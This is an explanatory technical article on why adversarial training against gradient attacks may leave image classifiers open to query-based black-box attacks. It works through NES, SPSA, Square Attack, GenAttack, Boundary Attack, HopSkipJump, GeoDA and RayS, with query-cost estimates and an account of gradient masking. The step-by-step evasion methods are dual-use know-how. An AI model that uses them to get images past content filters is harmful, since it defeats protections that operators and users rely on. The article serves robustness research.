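# Why adversarial training against gradient attacks can fail to improve robustness against query-based black-box attacks

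## Adversarial training and attackers who can only send queries

Adversarial training is a method for making machine-learning models harder to fool. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong, though a person would still read it correctly. The developer generates such examples, gives them their correct labels and trains the model on them. Developers usually generate them by following the model's gradient, which gives, for each part of the input, how fast the model's error would grow if that part changed a little. The US standards agency NIST (2025) lists adversarial training among three classes of defence that have held up against strong attacks, and Zimmer and Karame (2025), in *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, still treat it as the standard defence at training time.

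Many attackers can't access a model's gradients. Someone trying to get a picture past a content filter, for example, can usually only submit inputs and see the answers. Evidence on whether adversarial training stops such attackers is mixed. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) tested 13 attacks that work without the target's gradients on an adversarially trained image classifier, and at a small perturbation size each attack failed on more than 83% of the images. *Adversarial Training May Be a Double-Edged Sword* (Rahmati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Dai, 2021) found that adversarial training gave far less protection against attackers who see only the model's label than against attackers who have its gradients.

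### Small changes and how to measure them

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) shifted every value in a photograph by 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image can store. GoogLeNet, a leading image classifier of the time, then assigned the photograph to a different class. The researchers attributed this to many tiny changes adding up when each one pushes the model's output the same way.

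Suppose a grey picture has four pixels with brightness values 120, 130, 90 and 100 on a scale from 0 to 255, and a classifier adds the first and third values and subtracts the second and fourth. The score is 120 − 130 + 90 − 100 = −20, and a negative score means class A. Raising the first and third pixels by 8 and lowering the other two by 8 changes the score to 128 − 122 + 98 − 92 = +12. This flips the answer to class B, although each pixel moved by only about 3% of its range. Of the sixteen ways to move every pixel up or down by 8, only this one makes the score positive.

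A norm measures the size of such a change as a single number. Here the change is δ = (8, −8, 8, −8). Its ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel, 8. Its ℓ2 norm is its straight-line length, √(64 + 64 + 64 + 64) = 16, and its ℓ0 norm is the number of pixels changed, 4. The ε-ball around the original input is the set of all inputs within distance ε of it. In the ℓ∞ norm this ball is a box, since each pixel can change by up to ε regardless of the others. Two changes of the same size in one norm can have different sizes in another. For example, adding 16 to only one pixel also gives an ℓ2 norm of 16, but the result is well outside the ℓ∞ ball of radius 8.

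The ℓ∞ norm also does not reflect how much damage a change can do in a large picture. Goodfellow and colleagues calculated that the worst change to a linear classifier's input shifts the score by ε·m·n, where n is the number of inputs and m is the average size of the weights. For the four pixels, that is 8 × 1 × 4 = 32. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so the shift would be 24,576 with the same ε and m.

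The perturbation set is the set of changes an attacker may make, and the most common choice is the ε-ball. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) spells out the assumption behind this choice, which is that a change this small does not alter what the input truly shows, so any change in the model's answer is an error. Researchers often use an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32 photographs in ten classes, and 4/255 on the much larger ImageNet photographs. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that are nearly black and white, the usual radius is 0.3 of the full range. A radius of more than half the range is too large, because an attacker who can change every pixel by that much can turn any picture uniform grey, and no classifier could then identify it.

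### The min-max objective

Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters θ until the average loss L is small, the loss being a number that grows as the answer gets worse. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put in its place the worst loss anywhere in the perturbation set S:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

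Here x is an input, y its correct label, δ the change to x, and 𝒟 the data distribution. Solving the inner maximisation, inside the brackets, amounts to attacking the model. The outer minimisation trains the model on the results of the attack.

In practice, for each batch of inputs, the training program attacks the current model to find a damaging δ for each input, then updates θ using the loss at the altered inputs. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation, guarantees that this update lowers the worst-case loss, provided the attack has found the true maximum and the loss is smooth. Neither condition holds exactly for a neural network, as Mądry and colleagues acknowledged, but they reported that the worst-case loss on their training data still fell steadily.

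Two gradient methods dominate the inner maximisation. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes a single step:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

Each pixel moves by the full ε, up or down, in whichever direction increases the loss. On the four-pixel classifier, this gives the pattern (+, −, +, −) in one step, which is exactly the worst case because that classifier is linear. In a deep network, the gradient changes along the way, so one long step can miss the worst case. The method was designed to be fast, and *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out that it was not designed to find the smallest change that works.

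Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on an equal mix of clean MNIST digits and FGSM-altered ones, and its error rate on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. As a control, they trained on two kinds of random noise of the same size, and the error rates on FGSM examples stayed high, at 86.2% and 90.4%. Random changes usually cancel out at least partly, as they do in fourteen of the sixteen patterns for the four-pixel picture, so a model learns little from them about the worst direction.

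Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y))\big)$$

The step size α is smaller than ε, and the projection Π moves any pixel outside its permitted range back to the edge. Mądry and colleagues started each run from a random point in the ball. They trained with seven steps of size 2 in a ball of radius 8 for CIFAR-10, and with forty steps of size 0.01 in a ball of radius 0.3 for MNIST.

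"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" tested whether PGD finds the worst case by restarting it 100,000 times around each of several test images. The runs ended at many different points, but the losses there were nearly the same, with no extreme outliers. The paper conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, but conceded that isolated points of much higher loss might exist where gradient methods rarely arrive. It also expected attackers without gradients to do worse. It tested that expectation only with altered inputs built on another network, not with attacks that search by querying the target.

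### What the attacker sees

Researchers sort attacks by the information that the attacker has to work with. The four-pixel picture shows how much hangs on it.

| Attack | What the attacker has | On the four-pixel picture |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | The model's weights and gradients | Reads off the signs (+, −, +, −) and makes the change in one step |
| Score-based | A numerical score for every input sent | Raises one pixel by 1, sees −20 become −19 or −21, and learns one sign per query |
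| Decision-based | Only the final label for every input sent | Gets "class A" every time until the score passes zero |
| Transfer | A surrogate model of the attacker's own | Uses the surrogate's signs, and succeeds if they are close enough to the target's |

In a query-based black-box attack, the attacker sends inputs to the target model and uses its outputs to choose the next input. The two kinds are score-based and decision-based attacks. In a pure transfer attack, the attacker sends the target only the finished input. The literature calls all of these attacks "black-box", which causes confusion, because a model can resist inputs built on a surrogate model and still be fooled by a long search that queries it directly.

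Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) argue in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* that the label-only case matters most for deployed systems, because these rarely reveal their scores. In *SoK*, a survey of 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) distinguish an intermediate case, where the interface returns scores for only the few most likely classes. They also describe hybrid attacks, which query the target but use a surrogate model to find a good starting point or narrow the directions to try.

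Attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the attack reaches its goal within its limits. Robust accuracy, in the strict sense, is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly under every change in the perturbation set. Computing it exactly is infeasible for all but small networks. Djilani and colleagues note that for ε-balls the problem is NP-hard even for a network with one layer. Published robust accuracy is therefore the share of inputs still classified correctly under the strongest attack tried, and the true figure is the same or lower.

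The accuracy of the CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues adversarially trained depended heavily on the attack. The network classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly, but only 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. Its accuracy was 64.2% on PGD inputs built on a separately trained copy of the network and 86.0% on those built on an ordinarily trained copy, barely below its accuracy on unaltered images. The twenty-step attack's success rate is about 48% when measured only on images that the network classified correctly before the attack, so robust accuracy and attack success rate need not add up to 100%.

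### The containment argument

There is a simple reason to expect protection against gradient attacks to cover every other attack. Suppose that, for an input x with correct label y, the model outputs y at x + δ for every δ in the set S. Then any attack that returns x + δ with δ in S fails, whether the attacker chose δ using gradients, queries, a surrogate model or random guessing.

The argument still holds when training is good but not perfect. The usual cross-entropy loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. When the model answers wrongly, some other label is at least as probable as the correct one, so the correct label has a probability of at most one half and the loss is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. So if the min-max objective has the value ρ over the whole data distribution, the share of inputs with any error inside the set is at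 most ρ/0.69. If ρ is 0.07, for example, no attack that stays inside the set can succeed on more than roughly 10% of inputs.

An attacker who holds the weights can run the model privately on as many inputs as they like, so every query-based attack is also open to a white-box attacker. For this reason, Carlini and colleagues hold that white-box robustness implies black-box robustness, but not the reverse. The implication requires robustness against every white-box attack, including a slow search that ignores the gradient, which is a stronger property than surviving PGD.

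If a query-based attack does succeed against an adversarially trained model, then, one of the argument's premises has failed for that input.

### Three premises that can fail

The inner maximisation may have missed errors. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, put this formally. Write R(θ) for the true worst-case risk, the quantity in the min-max objective, and R̂(θ, a) for the risk under one particular attack a. Because no attack can exceed the true maximum, R̂ is never larger than R, and they call the difference the model's obscurity to that attack:

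$$\mathrm{Obscurity}(\theta, a) = R(\theta) - \hat{R}(\theta, a) \ge 0$$

Adversarial training lowers R̂ because R itself is not available. R̂ can fall because R has fallen, which is real robustness, or because the obscurity has grown, which means the training attack no longer finds errors that still exist. The best-known way for the obscurity to grow is gradient masking, in which gradients fail to lead to nearby errors. Gradient masking may not affect an attacker who never uses the gradient.

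Attackers may also search outside S, the set the guarantee covers. An attacker whose own set of acceptable changes is S′ can use any change in S′ that is not in S. On the four-pixel picture, raising the first pixel by 21 takes the score from −20 to +1. That change has an ℓ∞ norm of 21, so training on a ball of radius 8 gives no assurance about it. Carlini and colleagues insist that such a result does not break a defence that claimed robustness only within the ball, though they regard it as useful to know. Real attackers need not stay within the ball. A malware writer, for example, needs the altered program to still run and do its work, and may be free to change as much of it as that allows.

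Finally, robustness on the training inputs may not carry over to new ones, because the objective is an average over the whole distribution and the developer has only a finite sample of it. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) reports a CIFAR-10 network that correctly classified all of its training images even when an adversary altered them, but only 47% of altered test images. On MNIST, the same procedure gave around 90% accuracy on altered test images, with a relatively small gap between training and test.

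Longer training can widen the gap. In ordinary deep learning, developers commonly train for as long as the training loss keeps falling, because the test loss generally falls with it. But *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020) found that in adversarial training, error on attacked test images drops briefly after the developer lowers the learning rate, then climbs for the rest of the run. This happened with FGSM, PGD and TRADES. For TRADES, one of the strongest training methods of the time, this error had risen to 50.6% by the end. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) found the same pattern on CIFAR-10, severe at a radius of 8/255 and much milder at 2/255.

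Poor generalisation leaves errors inside the perturbation set around new inputs, so a query-based attack nearly always has something to find. A network with 47% robust accuracy has an error inside that set for more than half of its test images. But PGD can find these errors just as well, so poor generalisation, unlike the other failures, cannot by itself explain why a query-based attack would succeed where a gradient attack fails.

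### The cost in queries

If a model still makes errors after adversarial training, a black-box attacker's problem is how long it takes to find one. Suya and colleagues list three practical limits on the search: caps on the rate of requests, the price of each request, and the wish to avoid suspicion. At the other extreme, they describe a model that runs on the attacker's own machine, inside a secure enclave (a hardware compartment that hides its weights), where queries are free and unlimited. NIST says the main challenge for these attacks is reducing the number of queries, and that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000.

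The min-max objective does not include the number of queries an attacker needs. Let N(x) be the number of queries a given attack sends before it finds a misclassified input inside the perturbation set around x, with N(x) infinite if it never finds one. The attack success rate at a query budget Q is the share of inputs for which N(x) is at most Q. Successful adversarial training makes N(x) infinite for more inputs. It does not directly train the model to increase N(x) for the rest, so an attack could need 200 queries against one model and 200,000 against another with the same worst-case loss.

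According to Rahmati and colleagues, researchers consider a white-box attack strong if it finds a very small perturbation, and a black-box attack strong if its perturbation is small after a given number of queries. A defense that works against one kind of attack may therefore fail against the other. Suppose an ordinary model has errors near every test image, but an attack typically needs 5,000 queries to reach one, while an adversarially trained model has errors near only half of the images, but the same attack reaches those in 300. The trained model is safer against an attacker with unlimited queries but easier to fool for one limited to 500 queries per image.

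## How query-based attacks search for an error

The number of queries an attacker needs depends on how the attack uses each answer to choose the next query. If the model returns scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient from them, or try random changes and keep the ones that help. If it returns only labels, the attacker usually starts from an input that the model already gets wrong, however distorted, and moves it closer to the original. Targeted attacks, which aim for one particular wrong class, generally take more queries than untargeted attacks, which accept any wrong class.

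### Estimating the gradient from scores

The simplest way to estimate a gradient is to raise and lower one pixel value at a time and measure how the score changes. This takes two queries per value. Alzantot, Zhang and colleagues (2018) calculate in *GenAttack* that one full gradient would take 536,406 queries on Inception-v3, which classifies colour images of 299 by 299 pixels.

NES (natural evolution strategies) changes all the pixels at once. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, used it as follows. The attacker draws a random direction u, sends the two inputs x + σu and x − σu, and multiplies the difference between their scores by u. Averaging over n directions gives the estimate:

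$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{F(x+\sigma u_i)-F(x-\sigma u_i)}{2\sigma}\,u_i$$

F is the score, such as the probability of the class the attacker wants, and σ sets the size of the step used to estimate the gradient. The attacker then takes an ordinary PGD step using the signs of ĝ and repeats the process from the new input. With a budget of 10,000 queries and 100 queries per estimate, the attacker can take 100 PGD steps.

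Uesato and colleagues turned SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation) into an attack. SPSA uses the same formula as NES, but sets each entry of u to +1 or −1 at random instead of drawing it from a normal distribution. Their F is the margin, which is the correct class's score minus the highest other score. The margin is negative when the model is wrong, so the attacker tries to lower it. They found that SPSA worked reliably, but thought the choice among such methods mattered little.

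Both methods measure how the score changes over a region around x, rather than the slope exactly at x. NES estimates the gradient of the average score over noisy copies of x, and σ sets how far the copies spread. Uesato and colleagues point out that an exact gradient describes only an infinitesimally small region, whereas SPSA measures how the score changes over steps of a finite size.

### A gradient estimate by hand

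Take an input with two pixels, and let a and b be the attacker's changes to them. Suppose the margin is 20 − 3a + b. Its gradient is (−3, 1), but the attacker sees only the margin of each input sent. SPSA with σ = 1 and two directions gives:

| Direction u | Margin at +u | Margin at −u | Slope along u | Slope times u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 18 | 22 | −2 | (−2, −2) |
| (1, −1) | 16 | 24 | −4 | (−4, 4) |

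After four queries, the average of the last column is (−3, 1), which is the exact gradient. To lower the margin, the attacker raises the first pixel and lowers the second. If each pixel may move by 8, the change (8, −8) gives a margin of 20 − 24 − 8 = −12, so the fifth query confirms an error. The exact match was lucky, because if both directions had come out as (1, 1), the estimate would have been (−2, −2), which has the wrong sign for the second pixel.

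Now suppose the model rounds its margin to the nearest ten. The gradient of the rounded margin is zero almost everywhere, so it gives PGD no direction to step in. SPSA with σ = 1 also fails, because all four rounded margins are 20. But with σ = 5 the four margins are 10, 30, 0 and 40, which rounding leaves unchanged, so the estimate is again (−3, 1). A search with a large enough finite step can therefore find a direction that lowers the margin even where the local gradient is zero, which is why such attacks can expose gradient masking.

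### Keeping random changes that help

An attacker can also use scores without estimating a gradient at all. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, start by covering the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each of which shifts every colour channel up or down by the full ε. The attacker then repeats a simple loop:

1. Pick a square at a random position in the image.
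2. For each colour, set the change across the whole square to +ε or −ε at random.
3. Send the new image, and keep it only if the margin has fallen.

Each attempt uses one query. The squares shrink on a fixed schedule. On a 224 by 224 pixel image with a limit of 10,000 queries, they start at about 50 pixels wide and end at about 3. From the first query onward, nearly every pixel stays at the edge of its permitted range, so the attack always uses almost all of the permitted change.

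The shape of the update matters because most of the attacked classifiers slide small filters across the image, and a change affects a filter most when it covers the filter's whole window. Sixteen changed pixels arranged in a 4-by-4 square fill the window of a 3-by-3 filter at four positions, while the same number in a 2-by-8 strip never fill it.

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested this on a normally trained ResNet-50, a common ImageNet classifier. When they scattered the changed pixels at random and chose each sign independently, the attack took 401 queries on average. Giving all the changed pixels in a colour channel the same sign reduced this to 339, and also grouping them into a square reduced it to 73. On another network, VGG-16, the median was a single query, so the stripes alone caused errors on at least half of the images.

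GenAttack uses a genetic algorithm, which keeps a small population of altered images and breeds new ones from the best. Alzantot and colleagues used a population of six. The attacker first adds random noise within the ε-ball to six copies of the original image and queries the model with each one. A copy's fitness is the logarithm of the target class's probability minus the logarithm of all the other classes' combined probability. The fittest copy goes into the next generation unchanged. To make each of the others, the attacker picks two parents, favouring fitter ones, takes each pixel value from one parent or the other, adds noise to a few values, and projects the result back into the ε-ball, as in PGD. A larger population needs fewer generations but more queries per generation, and they found six to be a reasonable compromise.

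Despite their different methods, GenAttack and NES need similar numbers of queries. For targeted attacks on Inception-v3 with ε = 0.05 on a 0-to-1 pixel scale, Alzantot and colleagues reported a median of 11,081 queries for GenAttack and 14,737 for NES. But Ilyas and colleagues reported 11,550 for NES on the same architecture with the same ε, so GenAttack's advantage may come mostly from differences in how the two teams tested the attacks.

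### Working from labels alone

When the target returns only labels, small changes to the original image usually leave the label unchanged, so the attacker learns nothing from them. Ilyas and colleagues addressed this by estimating a score from the labels. The attacker starts from an image of the target class, sends many noisy copies of the current image and counts how often the target class comes back. NES can then use that count in place of a probability, while the attacker gradually brings the image closer to the original. Because each score now takes many queries, the median rose to 2.7 million queries, from 11,550 with full scores. At $2.40 per thousand queries, the price the researchers quote for one commercial image classifier in 2018, that is about $6,500 instead of $28.

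The Boundary Attack of Brendel and colleagues uses the labels directly. For an untargeted attack, the attacker draws images of pure random noise until the model gives one of them a label other than the original's. For a targeted attack, the starting point is any image that the model assigns to the target class. From there, the attacker takes a random walk along the decision boundary. Each move has two parts:

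- a random sideways step that keeps the distance to the original the same;
- a small step towards the original.

If the model still gives a wrong answer, the attacker keeps the new image, and otherwise goes back to the previous one.

The size of the sideways step depends on the shape of the boundary. Near a flat boundary, about half of small sideways steps should stay on the wrong side. If far fewer do, the step is too long for the boundary's local shape, so the attacker shortens it. If about half or more do, the attacker lengthens it. The attacker adjusts the length of the step towards the original in a similar way, and the search ends when that length is almost zero.

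Running the Boundary Attack until it stopped improving took an average of 1.2 million queries per image on ResNet-50. DeepFool, a white-box attack, needed about 7 predictions and 37 gradient computations to find perturbations of similar size. However, Brendel and colleagues note that an attacker who only needs a change too small to see can stop far earlier.

### Estimating which way the boundary faces

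The Boundary Attack wastes information, because a rejected step tells the attacker something about where the boundary lies but has no influence on the next direction. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, use the rejected steps as well. Their attack repeats three stages:

1. **Find the boundary.** Starting from an image the model gets wrong, the attacker tests the midpoint between it and the original, keeps the half in which the label changes, and repeats until the remaining gap is tiny.
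2. **Estimate the normal.** The normal is the direction at right angles to the boundary. The attacker sends about 100 slightly altered copies of the boundary image, each shifted in a random direction, and averages those directions, counting a direction as positive if the label is wrong and negative if it is right.
3. **Step into the wrong region.** The attacker moves along the estimated normal, halving the step until the label is wrong, and then returns to stage 1.

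The number of random directions grows in proportion to the square root of the round number. Stage 1 never lands exactly on the boundary, so more of the copies fall on one side. The attacker corrects for this by subtracting the average answer from each answer.

An attacker learns much less from a label than from a score. In the two-pixel example, four scores gave the exact gradient. With labels, the attacker starts from the change (5, −5), which lies on the boundary because its margin is zero, and tries the four directions (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). The first two give wrong labels and the last two give right ones, so the average is (1, 0), about 18 degrees from the true normal, which points along (3, −1). The average's second component is zero, so the attacker doesn't learn which way to move the second pixel.

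Using the rejected steps greatly reduces the number of queries an attack needs. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, Chen and colleagues report that an attack using them reached a median ℓ2 perturbation of 0.56 after 1,000 queries, compared with 2.78 for the Boundary Attack. After 20,000 queries, the medians were 0.13 and 0.27.

GeoDA (Rahmati et al., 2020) estimates the normal in almost the same way but uses it differently. The method relies on the assumption that the boundary is nearly flat close to the image. The shortest path from a point to a flat surface is along the normal, so the attacker returns to the original image and searches outwards along the estimated normal until the label changes. This gives a closer boundary point, where the attacker estimates the normal again. For ℓ∞ perturbations, the attacker instead searches along the vector of the signs of the normal's components.

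Rahmati and colleagues also worked out how to divide the queries between rounds. Errors in the estimate matter less early on, when the distance can still shrink a lot, so the attack uses 70 queries in the first round and about 1.4 times as many in each later round as in the one before.

Both attacks work best when the boundary is not too curved. Reza, Rahmati and colleagues (2023), in *CGBA*, point out that if the boundary curves sharply, a straight line along the estimated normal may miss the misclassified region. Their attack instead searches along a semicircle between the original input and the current boundary point.

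### Measuring distances along rays

RayS (Chen and Gu, 2020) searches for the direction that reaches the decision boundary in the shortest distance, without estimating a gradient or a normal to the boundary. The attacker tries only directions in which every pixel value moves by the same amount, up or down. The search starts with every pixel moving up. The attacker then flips the signs of one block of pixels at a time, starting with the whole image, then halves, then quarters, and so on.

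Most flips take only one query. In the two-pixel example, the direction (1, 1) reaches the boundary when each pixel has moved by 10. The attacker first tries the flipped direction (1, −1) at the same distance of 10. The model is wrong there, so this direction must reach the boundary sooner, and a binary search finds the boundary at 5. The attacker then flips the first pixel as well, to get (−1, −1), and tries it at 5. The model is still right, so the attacker drops that direction after a single query.

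*RayS* argues that distance to the decision boundary guides an attack better than a loss does. If the correct class has a probability of 0.4, PGD with cross-entropy computes the same loss whether the strongest rival class has 0.39 or 0.1, even though the first input is far closer to an error. Comparing distances avoids this problem because distance is the quantity the attacker wants to reduce.

*ADBA* (2024) saves further queries by not locating the boundary exactly. The attacker tries two directions at the same distance and, if only one causes an error, keeps that one.

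Published comparisons between these attacks depend heavily on the set-up. Chen and Gu report that RayS fooled an ImageNet ResNet-50 on 99.8% of images within ε = 0.05 and 10,000 queries, while HopSkipJump fooled it on 19.9%. But Chen, Jordan and Wainwright reported a median ℓ∞ perturbation of 0.017 for HopSkipJump after 5,000 queries on the same kind of network, so it fooled the model within 0.05 on more than half of their images. On CIFAR-10, Chen and Gu found almost equal success rates for the two attacks, though RayS used a median of 344 queries and HopSkipJump used 714.

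### Why larger inputs cost more queries

A gradient has one entry for each input value, but a pair of score queries gives only one number, the slope along one direction. Suppose the score is linear over the step, with gradient g, and the attacker uses n random directions with entries of +1 and −1. Each term of the estimate contains the correct value for every pixel plus interference from all the others. For an input with d values, the expected squared error is:

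$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat{g}-g\|_2^2 = \frac{d-1}{n}\,\|g\|_2^2$$

In the two-pixel example with one direction, the formula gives an error of 1 × (3² + 1²) = 10, which matches the squared distance of 1 + 9 = 10 between the estimate (−2, −2) and (−3, 1).

The attacker must therefore increase n in proportion to d to keep the same relative accuracy. An estimate within about 60 degrees of the true gradient requires roughly (d − 1)/3 directions. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, that is about 1,000 directions, or 2,000 queries. For a 224-by-224-pixel ImageNet image, which has 150,528 values, it is about 50,000 directions, or 100,000 queries.

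In practice, attackers accept much worse gradient estimates, because many rough steps together still make progress. A whole targeted attack on Inception-v3 with NES takes a median of 11,550 queries, about a fiftieth of the number needed to estimate a single gradient one pixel value at a time.

Label-only attacks face the same growth. For the averaged direction that GeoDA computes from N queries, Rahmati and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − p:

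$$\|\bar{\mu}_N-\mu\| \le \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(R)}{N}}+\sqrt{\frac{2\lambda_{\max}\log(1/p)}{N}}$$

Here μ is the average the attacker would get from unlimited queries. Tr(R) is the total variance of the random changes over all dimensions, and λ_max is the largest variance in any one direction. If the attacker varies every pixel independently, Tr(R) grows roughly in proportion to d, so N must grow with it to keep the first term constant.

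An attack uses most of its queries to choose a direction, because finding the boundary along a known line takes relatively few. With the ℓ2 precision that Chen and colleagues recommend for HopSkipJump, binary search takes about 18 queries for a CIFAR-10 image and 26 for an ImageNet image.

Random search also becomes less effective as the input dimension d grows. For a version of Square Attack with independent signs, Andriushchenko and colleagues prove a lower bound on how well a random update aligns with any given direction. For a fixed square size, this bound shrinks in proportion to 1/d.

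The experiments show the same trend, though they don't isolate the number of dimensions. GenAttack needed a median of 804 queries on CIFAR-10, but its basic form needed 97,493 on Inception-v3. Inception-v3's inputs have 87 times as many values, but the model also has a thousand classes instead of ten. HopSkipJump had not converged on ImageNet after 25,000 queries, and Chen and colleagues suspect both input size and the smoothness of the boundary contribute.

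### Searching fewer dimensions

Attackers can use fewer queries by searching only a subspace, a small set of combined changes. Suppose an attacker divides a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into blocks of 7 by 7 and changes each block as a unit, separately for each colour. The search then has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 dimensions, the same number as for a CIFAR-10 image, instead of 150,528. An equally accurate estimate within the subspace takes about a forty-ninth of the queries.

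This works only if the subspace contains enough harmful directions. That is more likely with image classifiers, because neighbouring pixels tend to affect the score in similar ways. RayS therefore flips large blocks first, and Square Attack changes whole squares. GenAttack draws its noise at low resolution and enlarges it to the size of the image. With this change and a mutation rate that falls when progress stalls, its median query count on Inception-v3 dropped from 97,493 to 11,081. Alzantot and colleagues introduced both changes together, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the smaller search space.

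GeoDA offers a cleaner comparison. Its subspace version uses the discrete cosine transform, which describes a picture as a sum of wave patterns, from slow changes across the whole image to rapid flicker between neighbouring pixels. The attacker draws random changes only from the slow, low-frequency patterns. The median perturbations on an ImageNet ResNet-50 were:

| Queries | ℓ2, all dimensions | ℓ2, low frequencies | ℓ∞, all dimensions | ℓ∞, low frequencies |
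|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11.76 | 8.16 | 0.053 | 0.022 |
| 5,000 | 3.35 | 2.51 | 0.022 | 0.008 |
| 20,000 | 1.06 | 1.01 | 0.009 | 0.003 |

In the ℓ2 norm, searching within the subspace reduced the perturbation by 31% at 1,000 queries but by only 5% at 20,000. An attacker with many queries can search all the dimensions, and the best direction may lie outside the subspace. In the ℓ∞ norm, the advantage remained large at every query budget.

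Other attackers choose the subspace from data. Andriushchenko and colleagues describe earlier attacks that search along the directions in which natural images vary most, or in the compressed representation of an auto-encoder, a network trained to compress images and reconstruct them. Rahmati and colleagues also tried a hybrid attack and found that biasing GeoDA's random directions with a surrogate model's gradient significantly improved its estimates.

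### What each attack depends on

PGD uses only the gradient of the loss at the current input. Of the query-based attacks, NES and SPSA are the most similar to PGD. Their estimates approach that gradient as σ shrinks and the number of directions grows, so on a model with a smooth loss they act like a slower, noisier PGD. Training against PGD should then protect against them too. The other attacks rely on properties that PGD doesn't use, and adversarial training may change those properties in either direction.

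| Attack | What the search depends on | How PGD's local gradient differs |
|---|---|---|
| NES and SPSA | The score changes over a finite step in random directions | It measures the slope at one point, and can be zero where the score changes a short distance away |
| Square Attack | The model is sensitive to large blocks of uniform change | It gives each pixel its own slope, and PGD doesn't test blocks as units |
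| GenAttack | Some of the altered images in a scattered population score better than others | It describes the surroundings of a single image |
| Boundary Attack | The boundary is flat enough for about half of the sideways steps to stay on the wrong side | It describes the loss at the current input, which may be far from the boundary |
| HopSkipJump and GeoDA | The boundary has low curvature near an image the model gets wrong | It needs no boundary point and makes no use of the boundary's shape |
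| RayS | Distances to the boundary differ between directions, including those that flip large blocks | It shows where the loss rises fastest at the start, which may not be the shortest way to an error |
| Low-frequency versions of GeoDA and GenAttack | Smooth changes across many pixels can cause errors | It covers all frequencies, including fine patterns that these searches leave out |

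## Training that hides the gradient and leaves the error in place

Adversarial training can cause gradient masking when its inner maximisation is weak. Training computes the loss only at the inputs the attack returns, so the loss can fall because the attack no longer finds the model's errors, even though those errors remain.

### A staircase with no slope

Consider a model with a single input x between 0 and 1, whose margin is:

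$$m(x) = 1 - \frac{2\,\lfloor 10x \rfloor}{10}$$

The brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. The margin is 1 when x is below 0.1 and drops by 0.2 each time x reaches another tenth. A negative margin means an error, and the margin first becomes negative at x = 0.6. If the original input is 0.35 and the attacker may change it by up to 0.3, the attacker can reach the errors from 0.6 to 0.65.

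At 0.35 the margin is 0.4 and its slope is zero. PGD moves in the direction of the slope's sign, so it stays at 0.35 however many steps it takes. If PGD starts from a random point instead, it has a one in twelve chance of landing on an error, and otherwise it stays where it landed.

An attacker who sees scores can send queries at 0.45, 0.55 and 0.65 and get margins of 0.2, 0 and −0.2. The model misclassifies the third. As with the rounded margin in the two-pixel example, the queries must be far enough apart. Two queries 0.1 apart always differ by one stair, but two queries 0.02 apart usually land on the same stair.

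A smooth model with margin 1 − 2x makes nearly the same errors as the staircase, starting just above x = 0.5 instead of at 0.6. But PGD follows the smooth model's slope to x = 0.65, where the margin is −0.3.

| | Margin that PGD finds | Worst margin within reach |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth model | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Staircase model | 0.4 | −0.2 |

Training against PGD would strongly favour the staircase, even though the staircase is barely more robust. Weaker attacks give a model more ways to lower its training loss without becoming much more robust. A one-step attack fails whenever the slope at the starting point poorly predicts how the loss changes further away.

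### What one-step training produced on ImageNet

Researchers documented this failure early in models trained against one-step attacks. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, show that when the model is flexible enough, one-step training has at least two very different best solutions. In one, the loss is close to zero throughout the perturbation set. In the other, which they call degenerate, the loss at the FGSM input is far below the true maximum:

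$$L\big(h(x_{\mathrm{FGSM}}),\,y\big) \ll \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(h(x'),\,y\big)$$

Here h is the model. Both solutions give a low training loss. Tramèr and colleagues compare the degenerate solution to reward hacking, where a system scores well on its formal objective in a way its designer did not intend.

They looked for it in an Inception-v3 network that Kurakin and others had adversarially trained on ImageNet. That training used Step-LL, a one-step attack like FGSM that pushes the image towards the class the model considers least likely. On average, Step-LL reached 19% of the loss that an iterative attack reached on an ordinary Inception-v3, but only 7% on the trained network. The changes made by the one-step and multi-step attacks also became less alike. Their average cosine similarity fell from 0.13 to 0.02, which means they were almost at right angles.

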